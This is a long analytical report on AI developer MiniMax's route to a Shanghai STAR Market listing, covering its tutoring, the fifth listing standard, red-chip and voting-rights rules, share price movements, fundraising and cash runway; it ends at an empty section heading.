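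The third progress report covers the period from 14 October and is due only after the quarter ends on 31 December, so its absence in early December would not indicate a delay. CITIC has until 15 January 2027 to submit it. If CITIC submits complete acceptance papers before the quarter ends, tutoring will be over and there may be no third quarterly report.

The status could have changed in the meantime. If CITIC had submitted complete papers on 14 October, for example, the Shanghai office would have had until about 11 November to finish its check. A submission that early is unlikely, because CITIC had only just listed preparing for acceptance as a task for the next stage. A submission in November would fit its plan better.

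The CSRC publishes the status of each tutoring case on its government services website, so a move to acceptance should appear there even if MiniMax doesn't announce it. The CSRC also publishes the securities firm's final tutoring report. That report must cover the problems CITIC found and the company's corrections, so it may include the reasons for the October finding on governance.

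## The STAR Market's entry rules for AI model companies after June 2026

On 17 June 2026, 19 days after MiniMax signed the tutoring agreement, the Shanghai exchange began allowing developers of AI models to use the STAR Market's "fifth listing standard", an entry test that requires no revenue or profit. The exchange will judge whether MiniMax meets the market's entry conditions.

The rules set separate tests for red-chip companies already listed abroad and for companies with weighted voting rights. MiniMax is both, though much of the press expected it to benefit from the rules. It comfortably passes the numerical parts of these tests. It also has enough revenue for one of the ordinary standards, so it probably does not need the fifth standard. It is less clear whether regulators will accept that its technology leads internationally and whether it must change its voting rules.

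### From drug developers to AI companies

The exchange created the fifth standard when it set up the STAR Market in 2019. A company using it needs an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan. Its main business or product must also have state approval, a large market and some results to date. A drug company needs at least one core product cleared for phase II trials, which first test how well a drug works in patients. Companies in other industries need a clear technical advantage.

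These conditions suited drug developers, which can go many years without sales but pass official checkpoints along the way. In mid-2025, all 20 companies listed under the standard developed new drugs, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026). The route had fallen out of use by then, and in March 2025 the CSRC promised to reopen it cautiously.

Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, announced a wider reform, nicknamed "1+6", on 18 June 2025 (Pan and Liu, 2025). The "1" was a new growth tier within the STAR Market for companies that are not yet profitable. One of the six other measures extended the fifth standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy", a Chinese term for businesses using drones and other low-flying aircraft.

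That left open what should count as "results" outside medicine, so the Shanghai Stock Exchange began writing guidelines for individual industries. Its *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第9号* (Guideline No. 9) requires rocket makers to have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology.

### Wu Qing's announcement and Guideline No. 10

On 17 June 2026, Wu told the opening session of the Lujiazui Forum, a financial conference in Shanghai, that the fifth standard would cover the AI model industry. The Shanghai Stock Exchange published the detailed rules the same day in its *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* (Guideline No. 10), which took effect immediately.

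The guideline covers companies whose main business is developing their own large AI models, providing services based on them or building applications. The models may be general-purpose or made for one industry. The Shanghai Stock Exchange gave its reasons in its drafting notes, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号——人工智能大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准》起草说明*. Model developers spend heavily on research, computing power and specialists for a long time before they can sell at scale, and the exchange considers their need for money from the capital market urgent.

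Guideline No. 10 turns the fifth standard's general wording into four requirements.

**Technical advantage.** The company must keep doing research and have made breakthroughs in key technology. It needs either a clear technical advantage and major research results, or the leading role in a national AI project. In its prospectus, it must support its case with evidence such as the size, performance, robustness and safety of its models, its progress on agents and multimodal models, and its rankings over the past year in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations. The exchange also asks how the company obtains and manages its data.

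**Results to date.** At least one model product must be on the market and in large-scale use when the company applies, with no serious technical setback since. The guideline sets no number for "large-scale". Companies can cite users or devices at the end of the accounting period, recent calls to their models, download rankings and use by businesses. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's English notice, *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set of Listing Standards* (2026), presents large-scale use as strong evidence that the product's business model works.

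The company must have the approvals that Chinese law requires to offer its models to the public and sell them, and must have completed the related assessments and filings. Investors can learn less about a product's commercial prospects from a model's approval than from a drug's, because drug approval largely depends on whether the drug is safe and works, while model approval is mostly a matter of compliance.

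The company must have a large, clearly defined target market with strong existing or potential demand, as well as a marked competitive advantage and room to grow.

The company must also rank near the top of its industry and have a definite plan for making money from its models. It must follow the rules on national security, personal data, intellectual property, online content and fair competition, as well as those on technology exports and cross-border data transfers if it does business abroad. The drafting notes describe investment by experienced specialist institutions as an important factor in judging the company's standing, but the guideline only requires the company to disclose whether it has such investors.

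MiniMax would have plenty of evidence of large-scale use. Its monthly active users and model call volume would be more persuasive than its cumulative total of 236 million users. Compliance could take more explaining, because MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China and American film studios are suing it over copyright. The guideline does not automatically bar a company with a pending lawsuit, but CITIC would have to examine the case and give a clear opinion on compliance.

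### The ordinary standards and MiniMax's revenue

The fifth standard is one of five alternatives, and an ordinary applicant needs to meet only one. The STAR Market listing rules of 2019 set the thresholds in the table. "Expected market value" means the issue price multiplied by the total number of shares after the offering.

| Standard | Expected market value, at least | Other conditions | MiniMax on its 2025 figures |
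|---|---:|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profits in the last two years totalling 50 million yuan, or a profit in the last year and revenue of 100 million yuan | Fails: no profit |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of 200 million yuan in the last year; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years | Passes |
| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year; net operating cash inflow of 100 million yuan over three years | Fails on cash flow, judging by its losses |
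| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year | Passes |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | State approval, large market, results to date, technical advantage | Passes on value; the rest is for the exchange to judge |

*Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) equated 4 billion yuan with US$591 million, or 6.77 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, MiniMax's 2025 revenue of US$79.04 million is about 535 million yuan, well above the 300 million yuan in the fourth standard. The average rate for 2025 would give a slightly higher figure, because the yuan was weaker during most of that year. The second standard's research test is even easier for MiniMax to meet, since the company spent more than three times its revenue on research in 2025.

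The exchange has revised the listing rules since 2019, but these thresholds appear unchanged. Its explanation of the April 2025 changes, *《上海证券交易所科创板股票上市规则（2025年4月修订）》修订说明* (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025), mainly covers audit committees and the duties of directors, managers and controllers. The draft revision it released for comment in January (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026) also dealt with the conduct of directors, controllers and board secretaries. Shen's figure of 4 billion yuan for the fifth standard also matches the 2019 text.

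An applicant must also fit the STAR Market's purpose of supporting companies with important technology of their own. The exchange proposed new rules on this in June 2026, and the consultation draft lists AI among the eligible industries, so MiniMax's line of business should not be an obstacle.

### Red-chip companies already listed abroad

MiniMax cannot rely on its revenue alone. Mainland securities rules count Hong Kong as outside the border, so MiniMax is a red-chip company already listed abroad. Since 2018 a pilot scheme has allowed red-chip companies to sell shares or depositary receipts on the mainland while keeping their foreign parent, as a guide by the law firm Han Kun explains. The CSRC sets the conditions in its implementing measures for the pilot. A company already listed abroad must meet one of two tests:

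- a market value of at least 200 billion yuan
- a market value of at least 20 billion yuan, internationally leading technology that it developed itself, a strong capacity for innovation and a relatively strong position among its competitors.

At first the CSRC admitted only companies worth at least 200 billion yuan. It added the lower threshold on 30 April 2020 to attract more companies back, according to CGTN's *China lowers threshold for red-chip firms to list on Chinese mainland* (2020). The measures now refer to IPO registration rules that the CSRC issued in 2023, so the current text is more recent than the 2020 change. In June 2025, Huanqiu gave the same two thresholds for Shenzhen's main board. A CSRC notice widening the pilot confirms that the scheme covers the STAR Market and that AI was among its original industries.

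The CSRC uses the average market value over the 120 trading days before the company applies to join the pilot. If the company has traded for fewer days, the average covers every trading day since its listing. Market value is converted into yuan at the central bank's official rate for the day before the application.

Shen's rate and an exchange rate of about HK$7.80 to the US dollar make one Hong Kong dollar worth roughly 0.87 yuan. On single days, MiniMax's market value compares with the thresholds as follows:

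| Date in 2026 | HK$ billion | Billion yuan | Above 200 billion yuan? | Above 20 billion yuan? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 29 May | 263 | 229 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 June | 222 | 193 | No | Yes |
| Mid-October | 66.9 | 58 | No | Yes |

MiniMax was therefore large enough for the higher threshold on the day it signed the tutoring agreement, but it fell below that threshold on the next trading day. Even an application on 29 May might have failed because the average market value was too low. MiniMax had traded for fewer than 120 days, so the average would have included prices from January, when the shares closed their first day at HK$345. With the number of shares in issue in April, an average market value of 200 billion yuan requires an average share price of about HK$735.

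An application in early December would use prices from about mid-June, which excludes the spring peak and includes the low value in mid-October. MiniMax would almost certainly miss the higher threshold. The lower threshold requires an average price of about HK$73, assuming the same number of shares, which is less than half the Hong Kong issue price. In mid-October MiniMax was still worth nearly three times that threshold. Because its share price has fallen, the listing now depends on the quality of its technology.

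The measures do not define "internationally leading" or name a benchmark. Guideline No. 10 best indicates what evidence a reviewer might accept, such as evaluation rankings, technical breakthroughs and actual use. MiniMax can cite M3's high scores in independent tests. It would also have to show that it developed the technology itself and holds a relatively strong position among its competitors, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and the American developers. The wording does not require it to be first, but one good release would make a weak case because rivals replace their models every few months.

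Under the measures, a pilot company should also be of considerable size, with a good public image and a "stable business model and profit model". The last phrase cannot mean that the company must already be profitable, because the same measures contain a rule for pilot companies that are not. This matters for MiniMax, which lost US$251 million last year even on its adjusted measure. Until an unprofitable pilot company makes a profit, its controller, directors and senior managers may not sell any of its shares that trade on a mainland exchange.

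If a company controls its mainland business through contracts, the CSRC also consults the ministry for that industry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Ministry of Commerce. MiniMax ended such contracts in 2025, so this consultation should not be needed. Regulators may still ask about MiniMax's dependence on the two companies through which Yan Junjie holds its internet licences.

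A red-chip company may follow the company law of its place of incorporation, but its shareholders' overall protection must be no weaker than under mainland rules. That protection includes their right to returns, their part in major decisions and their share of the assets if the company closes. MiniMax's lawyers would have to compare Cayman law and the company's constitution with the mainland requirements on each point.

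The measures also bar a red-chip company's existing investors from selling their shares in the mainland offering. A Shanghai IPO would therefore consist entirely of new shares, as MiniMax's 31 May announcement implied.

### Why MiniMax probably does not need the fifth standard

When Guideline No. 10 appeared, Shanghai Securities News wrote that it gave Zhipu and MiniMax more certainty and expected them to be the first to benefit. The 21st Century Business Herald used the two companies' revenue and losses to illustrate the reasoning behind the extension. Neither article examined whether MiniMax's foreign incorporation and unequal voting rights meant it had to meet different tests.

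The guideline applies only to companies that list under the fifth standard, and its stated purpose is to support good AI companies that have "not yet formed a certain scale of revenue". AI companies do not have to list under that standard. Zhipu, for example, is a mainland company to which the ordinary standards plainly apply, and its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan was more than twice the minimum revenue for the fourth standard.

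MiniMax's structure puts it further from the fifth standard. The exchange's 2020 STAR Market review rules exempted red-chip companies in the pilot and companies with weighted voting rights from the five ordinary standards, and set separate tests for each group. The exchange has since replaced those rules, but the Shenzhen Stock Exchange made the same division in a 2024 draft for ChiNext, its board for growth companies. The draft expressly limited the ordinary standards to mainland companies without weighted voting rights.

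The opposite reading is also arguable, because the article of the STAR Market listing rules that sets out the five standards does not contain Shenzhen's limitation, and Guideline No. 10 does not exclude red-chip companies. MiniMax might therefore be able to choose the fifth standard. But it would gain little, because it would still have to meet the pilot's threshold of 20 billion yuan, five times the fifth standard's minimum. If it also had to meet one of the ordinary standards, it could use the fourth, because it already has the required revenue and would avoid the guideline's extra tests.

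The guideline probably helps companies with little revenue the most. Shanghai Securities News also named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun, three Chinese model developers, as possible beneficiaries. The guideline does not lower any threshold that MiniMax has to meet, but it shows that the CSRC and the exchange want AI model companies on the STAR Market. MiniMax's advisers can also learn from it what evidence reviewers consider relevant, which is somewhat useful for an applicant whose case rests on its technology.

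MiniMax would probably be placed in the growth tier whichever listing standard it used, because the tier is for companies that are not yet profitable. It would then carry a special marker in Shanghai showing investors that it had not yet made a profit. Zhang (2026), writing in *Securities Times*, counted 39 companies in the tier in March and expected six to lose the marker after publishing their annual reports.

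### Weighted voting rights

Under the 2019 listing rules, a company with weighted voting rights can list on the STAR Market only if it has an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan, or at least 5 billion yuan together with revenue of at least 500 million yuan in the last year. MiniMax's mid-October value of about 58 billion yuan meets the 10 billion yuan threshold. Its revenue also exceeds 500 million yuan, but only by about 35 million yuan at Shen's exchange rate.

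The rules limit how the extra votes work. The exchange calls the shares that carry them "special voting shares". MiniMax's are its Class B shares.

| STAR Market condition | MiniMax in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| At most ten votes per special voting share | Ten |
| Holders are directors who have contributed greatly to the company, or entities that they control | Yan and Yun Yeyi, through their companies and trusts |
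| Holders together own at least 10% of the voting shares | 28.67% |
| Ordinary shares carry at least 10% of all votes | 22.3% |
| Both classes have otherwise equal rights | Yes |
| Special voting shares do not trade on the market | Only Class A shares trade |

MiniMax meets the numerical limits because it designed its shares for Hong Kong, which had similar ones. When it listed, HKEX rules also allowed no more than ten votes per share and required the holders to be directors. From 24 July 2026, however, Hong Kong allows new applicants worth at least HK$40 billion to issue shares with up to 20 votes, according to Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026). A company with 20-vote shares could not list in Shanghai with the same structure, because the cap there is ten.

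Li Dongfang and Li Gengkun (2023), two legal scholars who compared the rules of several exchanges, argued that mainland China's limits on unequal voting rights were too strict. They wanted lower entry requirements, balanced by more detailed disclosure and better protection for ordinary shareholders. Three differences in how the voting rights work could matter more to MiniMax than the entry requirements, which are not its main difficulty.

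The founders hold their Class B shares partly through trusts. The STAR Market allows a director to hold special voting shares through another entity only if the director actually controls it. Yan and Yun would have to show who can direct the trustees and what would happen if a trustee changed. Hong Kong accepted the arrangement, but the Shanghai exchange will make its own assessment.

Hong Kong and the STAR Market also differ slightly on when the extra votes end. Unlike Hong Kong's rules, the STAR Market rules convert every special voting share into an ordinary share if control of the company changes. They also end the extra votes on shares whose holder hands the voting power to someone else.

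MiniMax's voting rules differ most clearly from the STAR Market's on which decisions give every share one vote. The STAR Market's list largely matches MiniMax's five matters but adds mergers, divisions and changes of corporate form. Yan can therefore use his extra votes on a merger, which gives other shareholders less say than the Shanghai rules provide for.

The exchange might accept the existing arrangement if it found that Cayman law and MiniMax's other safeguards protected investors equally well overall. Otherwise MiniMax would have to amend its constitution before listing. The founders' extra votes do not count on constitutional changes, so they would need other shareholders to agree. Those shareholders would have good reason to agree, since the amendment would give them more influence over any future merger.

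## MiniMax's share price, losses and fundraising from June to December 2026

MiniMax's eligibility to list in Shanghai depends partly on its market value. In the six months after the tutoring agreement, that value fell by more than four-fifths, from HK$263 billion on 29 May to HK$46.7 billion on 3 December. In July the company raised three times as much from Hong Kong investors as it had in its IPO, so it can pay its bills for now without a Shanghai listing. Under its own spending plans, however, the money could run out around the end of 2027.

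### The share price after 1 June

| Date in 2026 | Price, HK$ | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 June | 708 | Close on the first trading day after the Shanghai announcement |
| 8 July | 362.6 | Close on the last day of the first lock-up |
| 9 July | 297.4 | Close on the first day those holders could sell |
| 10 July | 268.6 | Close after MiniMax announced a share sale and a bond |
| 27 August | 314 | Midday price, a day after the half-year results |
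| 16 October | 185.1 | Price during trading, as the press covered the second tutoring report |
| 20 October | 168.3 | Lowest price of the day, and the lowest since listing at that point |
| 2 December | about 111 | Close implied by the next day's rise |
| 3 December | 132.6 | Up more than 19%; M4 model released that evening |
| 4 December | about 178 | Late morning, up 34% |

MiniMax's shares lost almost half their value between 1 June and 8 July, before the lock-up ended. Zhipu's shares were still rising for much of that time and peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June, according to Eastmoney, so a general retreat from Chinese AI companies doesn't explain MiniMax's fall in the first three weeks of June. MiniMax's lock-up was much larger than Zhipu's, and investors may have been selling before it ended.

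Analysts at Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Citi remained optimistic in the first week of July, rating the shares a "buy" with price targets of HK$860, HK$500 and HK$533 respectively, according to a commentary in TMTPost. By early December the shares were worth about a third of the lowest target.

### The end of the lock-up

Many early holders could first sell their shares on Thursday 9 July, the day after their lock-up ended. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) put the number of MiniMax shares released at 150 million out of 314 million, compared with only 25.68 million out of 446 million for Zhipu that week. Other estimates for MiniMax were as low as 107 million, still more than three times the number of shares sold in the IPO.

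Stevan Tam of Fulbright Financial told Chan that investors would probably want to lock in profits, and that large share sales by the companies themselves could add to the pressure. Both happened to MiniMax within three days. Its shares fell 17.98% on 9 July, and The Standard reported HK$6.84 billion in trading that day.

At that day's prices, HK$6.84 billion would buy roughly 20 million shares, a small part of the 150 million released. Most of the newly freed holders therefore kept their shares that day. Several, including cornerstone and strategic investors, had promised to. According to the TMTPost commentary, these promises were not legally binding, financial investors would eventually want to sell, and a second release, of about 12% of the shares, was expected between late August and early October.

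Before trading began on Friday 10 July, MiniMax announced that it would sell new shares at HK$268, about 10% below Thursday's close. The stock closed that day at HK$268.60 (Liu, 2026, *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day*). Dilution from the sale should have lowered the value of each existing share by only about 1%. The rest of Friday's fall probably came from the extra supply of shares and from what investors inferred from the company raising so much money at a discount.

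### Explanations for the autumn fall

The shares recovered in August. On the 6th they joined Stock Connect, which lets mainland investors buy selected Hong Kong shares, and rose as much as 22.77% during the day. They then fell from HK$314 on 27 August to HK$168.3 on 20 October.

Eastmoney's October article, which came from the 21st Century Business Herald, gave four reasons for the long decline since March:

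- MiniMax's shares had lost the premium they enjoyed when few AI model companies were listed.
- Investors had gone back to valuing the company on its results.
- Competition had shifted towards coding, which did not fit well with MiniMax's work on several media at once.
- The company's strategy had wavered.

The newspaper gave these reasons without citing investors. The first two would also apply to Zhipu, whose shares had fallen 82% from their peak by mid-October, compared with 86% for MiniMax. These similar falls suggest that much of the decline was common to both companies, though it came at different times. But Zhipu still traded at more than four times its IPO price, while MiniMax was close to its own, so investors had also come to rate MiniMax lower than Zhipu.

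The argument about coding is weaker. MiniMax had designed its recent text models largely for writing software, and even if its strategy had wavered, it had settled its priorities by August. That month Yan Junjie said that text models had priority for computing power and received about four times the training resources of video models, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026).

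Price competition also grew in October. On 19 October MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, its first new text model in more than four months, and said it cost 70% less to use overall than M3. DeepSeek released a new model at about the same time and called it the best value available. MiniMax's shares rose the next day, then fell to HK$168.3 (Caixin, *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场*, 2026). Investors may have concluded that MiniMax would have to keep cutting prices to keep its customers.

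MiniMax's shares had fallen below their IPO price of HK$165 by 22 October and were at about HK$111 by 2 December. On 27 November, Caixin reported that Apple had removed a MiniMax chat app from the App Store over "pornographic content". The removal may have hurt the shares further, since chat apps provide much of the company's consumer revenue.

At HK$111 MiniMax was worth about 34 billion yuan, still above the lower Shanghai threshold of 20 billion yuan.

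### The M4 model and the December rise

On Thursday 3 December the shares rose more than 19% to HK$132.6. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026) reported the rise alongside the release of M4, MiniMax's new flagship model. MiniMax released M4 that evening, after the Hong Kong market had closed, so the release can't have caused the rise, although investors may have expected it or heard about it early.

Friday's trading better shows how investors received the model. The shares rose as much as 48%, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), while the wider market fell. They were up about 34% late in the morning, and the headline of 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* describes them as falling back after the initial jump.

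M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 66 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. In MiniMax's own tests, it ranked first among Chinese open-weight models on 27 of 30 measures, but behind the best closed models from abroad. To list in Shanghai, MiniMax will probably have to show that its technology leads internationally, and these results help its case but don't prove it.

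Investors had also worried that Chinese developers would run short of computing power. MiniMax adapted M4 to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, and 中国基金报's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026) emphasised that this made the company less dependent on any one chip supplier.

Index funds may have added to the demand. According to *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊万, 2026), MiniMax was due to join the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on Monday 7 December. Funds that track the index had to buy the shares by then. But the index compiler had announced the change on 20 November, so it was already public when the shares jumped.

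### The half-year accounts

MiniMax published its results for January to June on 26 August. The figures are unaudited and come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The margins and the last row are calculated from the other figures.

| US$ million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 116.6 | +283.1% |
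| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.8 | +464.8% |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 17.9% | |
| Reported net loss | 402.2 | 358.0 | −11.0% |
| Adjusted net loss | 138.7 | 293.0 | +111.2% |
| Difference between the two losses | 263.5 | 65.0 | −75.3% |

The two losses moved in opposite directions because MiniMax excludes some items from its adjusted loss. In its 2025 accounts, these were share-based pay, listing expenses and the fair value loss on its preferred shares. Share-based pay and listing expenses came to only US$31 million for all of 2025, so at least US$232 million of the US$263.5 million gap between the two losses in the first half of that year must have been fair value loss.

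The preferred shares became ordinary shares at the January listing, which ended that source of losses. The adjusted loss grew by US$154 million, but the gap between it and the reported loss shrank by US$198 million, so the reported loss fell by US$44 million even though the business itself was losing much more. Yicai Global's headline that MiniMax narrowed its loss is accurate only for the reported figure.

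The adjusted loss grew mainly because MiniMax spent more on research and development. It spent US$296.9 million in six months, more than in all of 2025 and more than two and a half times its revenue. Gross profit rose by only US$17 million.

### The shift to business customers

The Open Platform and other services for businesses earned US$73.9 million, or 63.4% of revenue, up from 30.3% a year earlier. Consumer revenue roughly doubled to about US$43 million. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* attributed the growth in total revenue to demand for cheaper Chinese models.

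Business customers have brought growth but much less profit per sale than before. In the first nine months of 2025, the Open Platform had a gross margin of 69.4%, compared with about 4.7% for the consumer products, according to the TMTPost commentary. The company's overall margin fell from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026, even though a shift towards business should have raised it. If the consumer apps made no gross profit, the business side's margin was about 28%, and it could have been higher only if the apps cost more to run than they earned.

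Yan told analysts in August that annual recurring revenue had passed US$800 million, or about US$67 million a month, compared with average monthly revenue of US$19 million in the first half. The August figure projects current business over a full year, but customers who pay by use can leave or spend less at any time. Yan also wanted M3.1 to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. Those savings would improve the margin only if MiniMax didn't pass them all on to customers, and it cut its prices sharply in October.

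### The July share sale and convertible bond

| Date in 2026 | Sale | Price per share, HK$ | New shares | Net proceeds, HK$ million |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | IPO, including extra shares | 165 | 33,577,240 | 5,293 |
| 14 July | Placing | 268 | 35,600,000 | 9,444 |
| 16 July | Convertible bond | 335 on conversion | None so far; up to 19,402,985 | 6,433 |
| Total | | | 69,177,240 | 21,170 |

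Morgan Stanley and UBS arranged the placing, a sale of new shares to selected investors instead of the public. The price of HK$268 was 9.89% below the previous day's close and 19.54% below the average of the previous five days, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026). At the 29 May price, MiniMax could have raised the same amount by issuing about 11.4 million shares instead of 35.6 million.

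MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* records that the placing increased the total number of shares from 313,635,308 to 349,235,308. The company's monthly return for October gives 352,480,183. The additional 3.2 million shares probably went to employees. No holder had converted any of the bond into shares, and the company had promised not to issue other new shares for 60 days after the placing, except under its staff share schemes or with the banks' agreement. The placing reduced Yan's stake from 25.22% to 22.65%, but he still had about 69% of the votes.

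A MiniMax subsidiary issued the HK$6.5 billion bond, which is due in 2027 and which the parent company guarantees. Holders can exchange it for Class A shares at HK$335 each, up to a maximum of 19,402,985 shares. MiniMax describes the bond as zero-coupon, meaning it pays no regular interest. The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reported a coupon of 2.75% a year and a repayment price of 102.75% of the amount borrowed. The company's description is more reliable on the coupon. The 2.75% is probably the extra sum due at repayment, which the report seems to include twice.

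### If the shares stay below HK$335

At the 3 December price of HK$132.6 a share, converting the whole bond would give its holders shares worth about HK$2.6 billion. If they hold it to maturity instead, MiniMax owes them at least HK$6.5 billion in cash, or HK$6.68 billion with the 2.75% premium. Holders therefore have no reason to convert unless the share price rises well above HK$335. With the premium, they would break even at maturity at about HK$344 a share, 2.6 times the 3 December price.

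If the share price stays below the bond's conversion price, existing shareholders avoid about 5% dilution, but MiniMax has to repay about US$850 million in 2027. It plans to spend 80% of the July proceeds, which include money from the bond, on computing and research by the end of that year, so it would have to repay the bond from its other cash or raise more money.

MiniMax can also repay the bond early if its share price is high enough. 华尔街见闻's *募资65亿 稀宇科技登陆离岸债市场* put the trigger at 120%, compared with the usual 130% for bonds sold outside the mainland. 120% of the conversion price is HK$402. Holders would then convert rather than accept less in cash, so MiniMax could use this right to turn the debt into shares. Analysts at the investment bank CICC considered the terms favourable to the company, but they help only if the shares roughly triple from their 3 December price.

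### The August circular and the general mandate

At the annual meeting on 11 June, MiniMax's shareholders gave the board a general mandate, which allowed it to issue up to 62,727,061 new Class A shares without further shareholder approval. That was 20% of all shares at the time. Within five weeks, the placing and the shares reserved for the bond had used 87.69% of the mandate.

In MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular dated 26 August, the board asked for a new mandate to issue up to 69,847,061 shares. It argued that without one the company would have little freedom to sell shares until the next annual meeting, expected in mid-June 2027. The company had no specific plan to use the mandate and was not negotiating any sale. If it used the mandate in full, existing public shareholders' stake would fall from 62.44% to 52.04%.

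Shareholders were due to vote on 15 September. Hong Kong's rules barred Yan, as a controlling shareholder, from voting in favour of an early renewal of this kind. Yun Yeyi could vote, and her ten-vote shares gave her more than a fifth of the votes that could be cast in favour. Eastmoney's October article did not give the result. No large issue had followed by the end of October, based on the number of shares at that date.

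Shareholders were due to vote at the same meeting on raising the limits on MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba's cloud business. The board wanted to raise the 2026 limit from US$115 million to US$300 million, with limits of US$400 million for 2027 and US$500 million for 2028. MiniMax had spent US$75.6 million with Alibaba Cloud in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. Alibaba could not vote on the change because it was an interested party.

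### How long the money could last

MiniMax's cash can be estimated from its last year-end balance, the money it has raised and its losses. Weiss Ratings, an American financial ratings firm, lists US$970 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, slightly less than the US$1.05 billion MiniMax reports for cash and all financial investments. Hong Kong dollar amounts are converted at the circular's rate of 7.837 to the US dollar.

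| | US$ million |
|---|---:|
| Cash and short-term investments, end of 2025 | 970 |
| Net proceeds of the IPO | +675 |
| Adjusted net loss, first half of 2026 | −293 |
| Net proceeds of the placing and bond | +2,026 |
| Estimated cash after the July fundraising | 3,378 |

According to the circular, MiniMax still had HK$16.2 billion (US$2.07 billion) of the money from its three sales on 21 August. If it had not spent any of its older cash, it would have had about US$3.04 billion altogether, which is close to the total estimated above after allowing for several weeks of spending.

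How long this lasts depends mainly on how much MiniMax spends and whether it has to repay the bond. In the first half of 2026 it lost about US$49 million a month on the adjusted measure. The research-related spending set out in the circular averages another US$92.6 million a month up to the end of 2027, for a total of about US$141 million a month.

| Cash used each month from July 2026 | Money runs out if the bond converts | Money runs out if MiniMax repays the bond |
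|---|---|---|
| US$49 million | Spring 2032 | Autumn 2030 |
| US$141 million | Mid-2028 | End of 2027 |

The higher rate is more realistic. By 21 August MiniMax had spent HK$1.01 billion of the July money, or about US$100 million a month. It had also spent all the IPO money meant for computing infrastructure, although in January it had allowed itself until the end of 2030 to spend it. With the shares far below HK$335, it will probably have to repay the bond. The end of 2027 is therefore the estimate closest to MiniMax's current position.

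These dates assume no new fundraising and no growth in gross profit. They also assume that the adjusted loss roughly equals the cash the business uses, which leaves out equipment purchases and payments made in advance or late. If revenue stayed at August's rate of US$67 million a month and the gross margin at 17.9%, MiniMax would earn only about US$8 million a month more in gross profit than in the first half, extending the end-of-2027 estimate by about a month. A higher margin or slower spending on research would make more difference.

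## The steps from tutoring to a first day of trading, and how long they take

MiniMax could start trading in Shanghai around July 2027 if every remaining step went quickly, or around September 2028 if several went slowly. Both dates are estimates based on legal time limits and how long other companies took. MiniMax gave no timetable in its May announcement. A date around the end of 2027 is more likely than either of these, so the company may need to raise money elsewhere first.

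### The legal time limits

Two sets of rules govern the process after tutoring. The CSRC's *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法* (2023) ("measures for the registration of initial public offerings") covers IPOs on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's own review rules set most of the deadlines. The exchange's deadlines below come from its 2024 consultation draft, and the final version may differ in places.

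| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Shanghai office of the CSRC checks the tutoring | 20 working days from complete papers |
| MiniMax applies to the exchange | Within 12 months of passing the check |
| Exchange decides whether to accept the application | 5 working days, plus up to 30 for MiniMax to correct the papers |
| Exchange sends its first questions | 20 working days from accepting the application |
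| Exchange sends further questions | 10 working days from each reply |
| MiniMax and its advisers reply | 3 months in total, over all rounds |
| CSRC decides on registration | 20 working days |
| Exchange and CSRC together | 3 months from accepting the application, not counting MiniMax's replies |
| MiniMax sells the shares | Within one year of registration |

The exchange and the CSRC have a combined three months for their reviews, and MiniMax has three months for its replies. An application should therefore take no more than six months from acceptance to registration. In practice it can take much longer, because many events pause these time limits.

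### The board plan and the shareholder vote

In May MiniMax's board agreed only to explore a listing. Before the company applies, the board has to adopt a full plan, including a study of whether the proposed use of the money raised is feasible. Shareholders then vote on the type and number of shares, who may buy them, and how the company will set the price and use the proceeds. They also decide how long their approval lasts and what powers the board has to carry out the sale.

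Hong Kong's rules require shareholders to approve new shares unless a general mandate already covers them. The mandate that MiniMax's board requested in August probably couldn't replace this vote, because the CSRC requires a shareholder resolution on details that a general mandate doesn't settle.

The shareholder vote can happen quickly. MiniMax allowed 20 days between its August circular and its September meeting, and Zhipu allowed 21 days between its board plan and its shareholders' vote. A change to MiniMax's constitution could take longer, because the founders can't use their extra votes to pass it.

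MiniMax can hold the vote while the Shanghai office is still checking CITIC's work, as Zhipu did. The plan would give investors their first figures for the size of the offering.

### The application and the exchange's questions

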